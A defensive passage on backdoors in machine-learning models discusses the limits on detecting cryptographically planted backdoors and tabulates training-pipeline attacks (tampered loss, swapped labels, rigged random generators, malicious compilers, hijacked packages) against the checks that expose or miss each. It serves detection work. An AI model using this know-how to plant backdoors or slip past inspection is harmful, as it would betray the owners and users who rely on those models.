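*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no test can detect every backdoor through queries alone, and that for some simple types of model, even examining the weights is not enough.

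The proofs that these backdoors are undetectable concern examiners with limited time. Vassilev and colleagues overstate this result by calling the backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal them. Childress and colleagues describe them more accurately as "computationally indistinguishable".

Tests can still find many backdoors, especially badly made ones. The theorems also don't apply to someone who reads the training code, repeats its steps or supplies its random numbers. An owner who suspects a code trojan can do all three before relying on a scan of the finished model.

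### Matching checks to attacks

Most entries in this table follow from how each attack works, not from an experiment that tested the check. "Graph comparison" means comparing the computational graph with a trusted copy.

| Attack | Checks that should expose it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor term in the loss | Graph comparison, or recomputing the loss during training | Testing the shape of the loss |
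| Labels swapped by the training software | Comparing the labels used in training with the stored ones | Graph comparison |
| Harmful data order | Reproducing the order from the recorded seed with clean software | Inspecting the stored data |
| Malicious augmentation | Reading the code, or comparing its output with a clean copy's for the same seed | Graph comparison |
| Chosen dropout units | Repeating steps with a clean dropout layer, or measuring accuracy for each class | Overall accuracy |
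| Tampered random number generator | Comparing its output with a trusted generator's for the same seed | Inspecting the weights |
| Hidden path in the architecture | Comparing the network with a trusted definition | Retraining, or comparing the weights |
| Malicious compiler | Recompiling with a clean compiler and comparing the results | Testing the model before compilation |
| Malicious runtime extension | Comparing runs with and without the extension | Ordinary malware scans |
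| Training data hidden in the weights | Reading the code, or comparing the weights with those from a clean run | Accuracy tests and network monitoring |
| Hijacked package release | Comparing the package with its public source | Checking a signature from a compromised release system |
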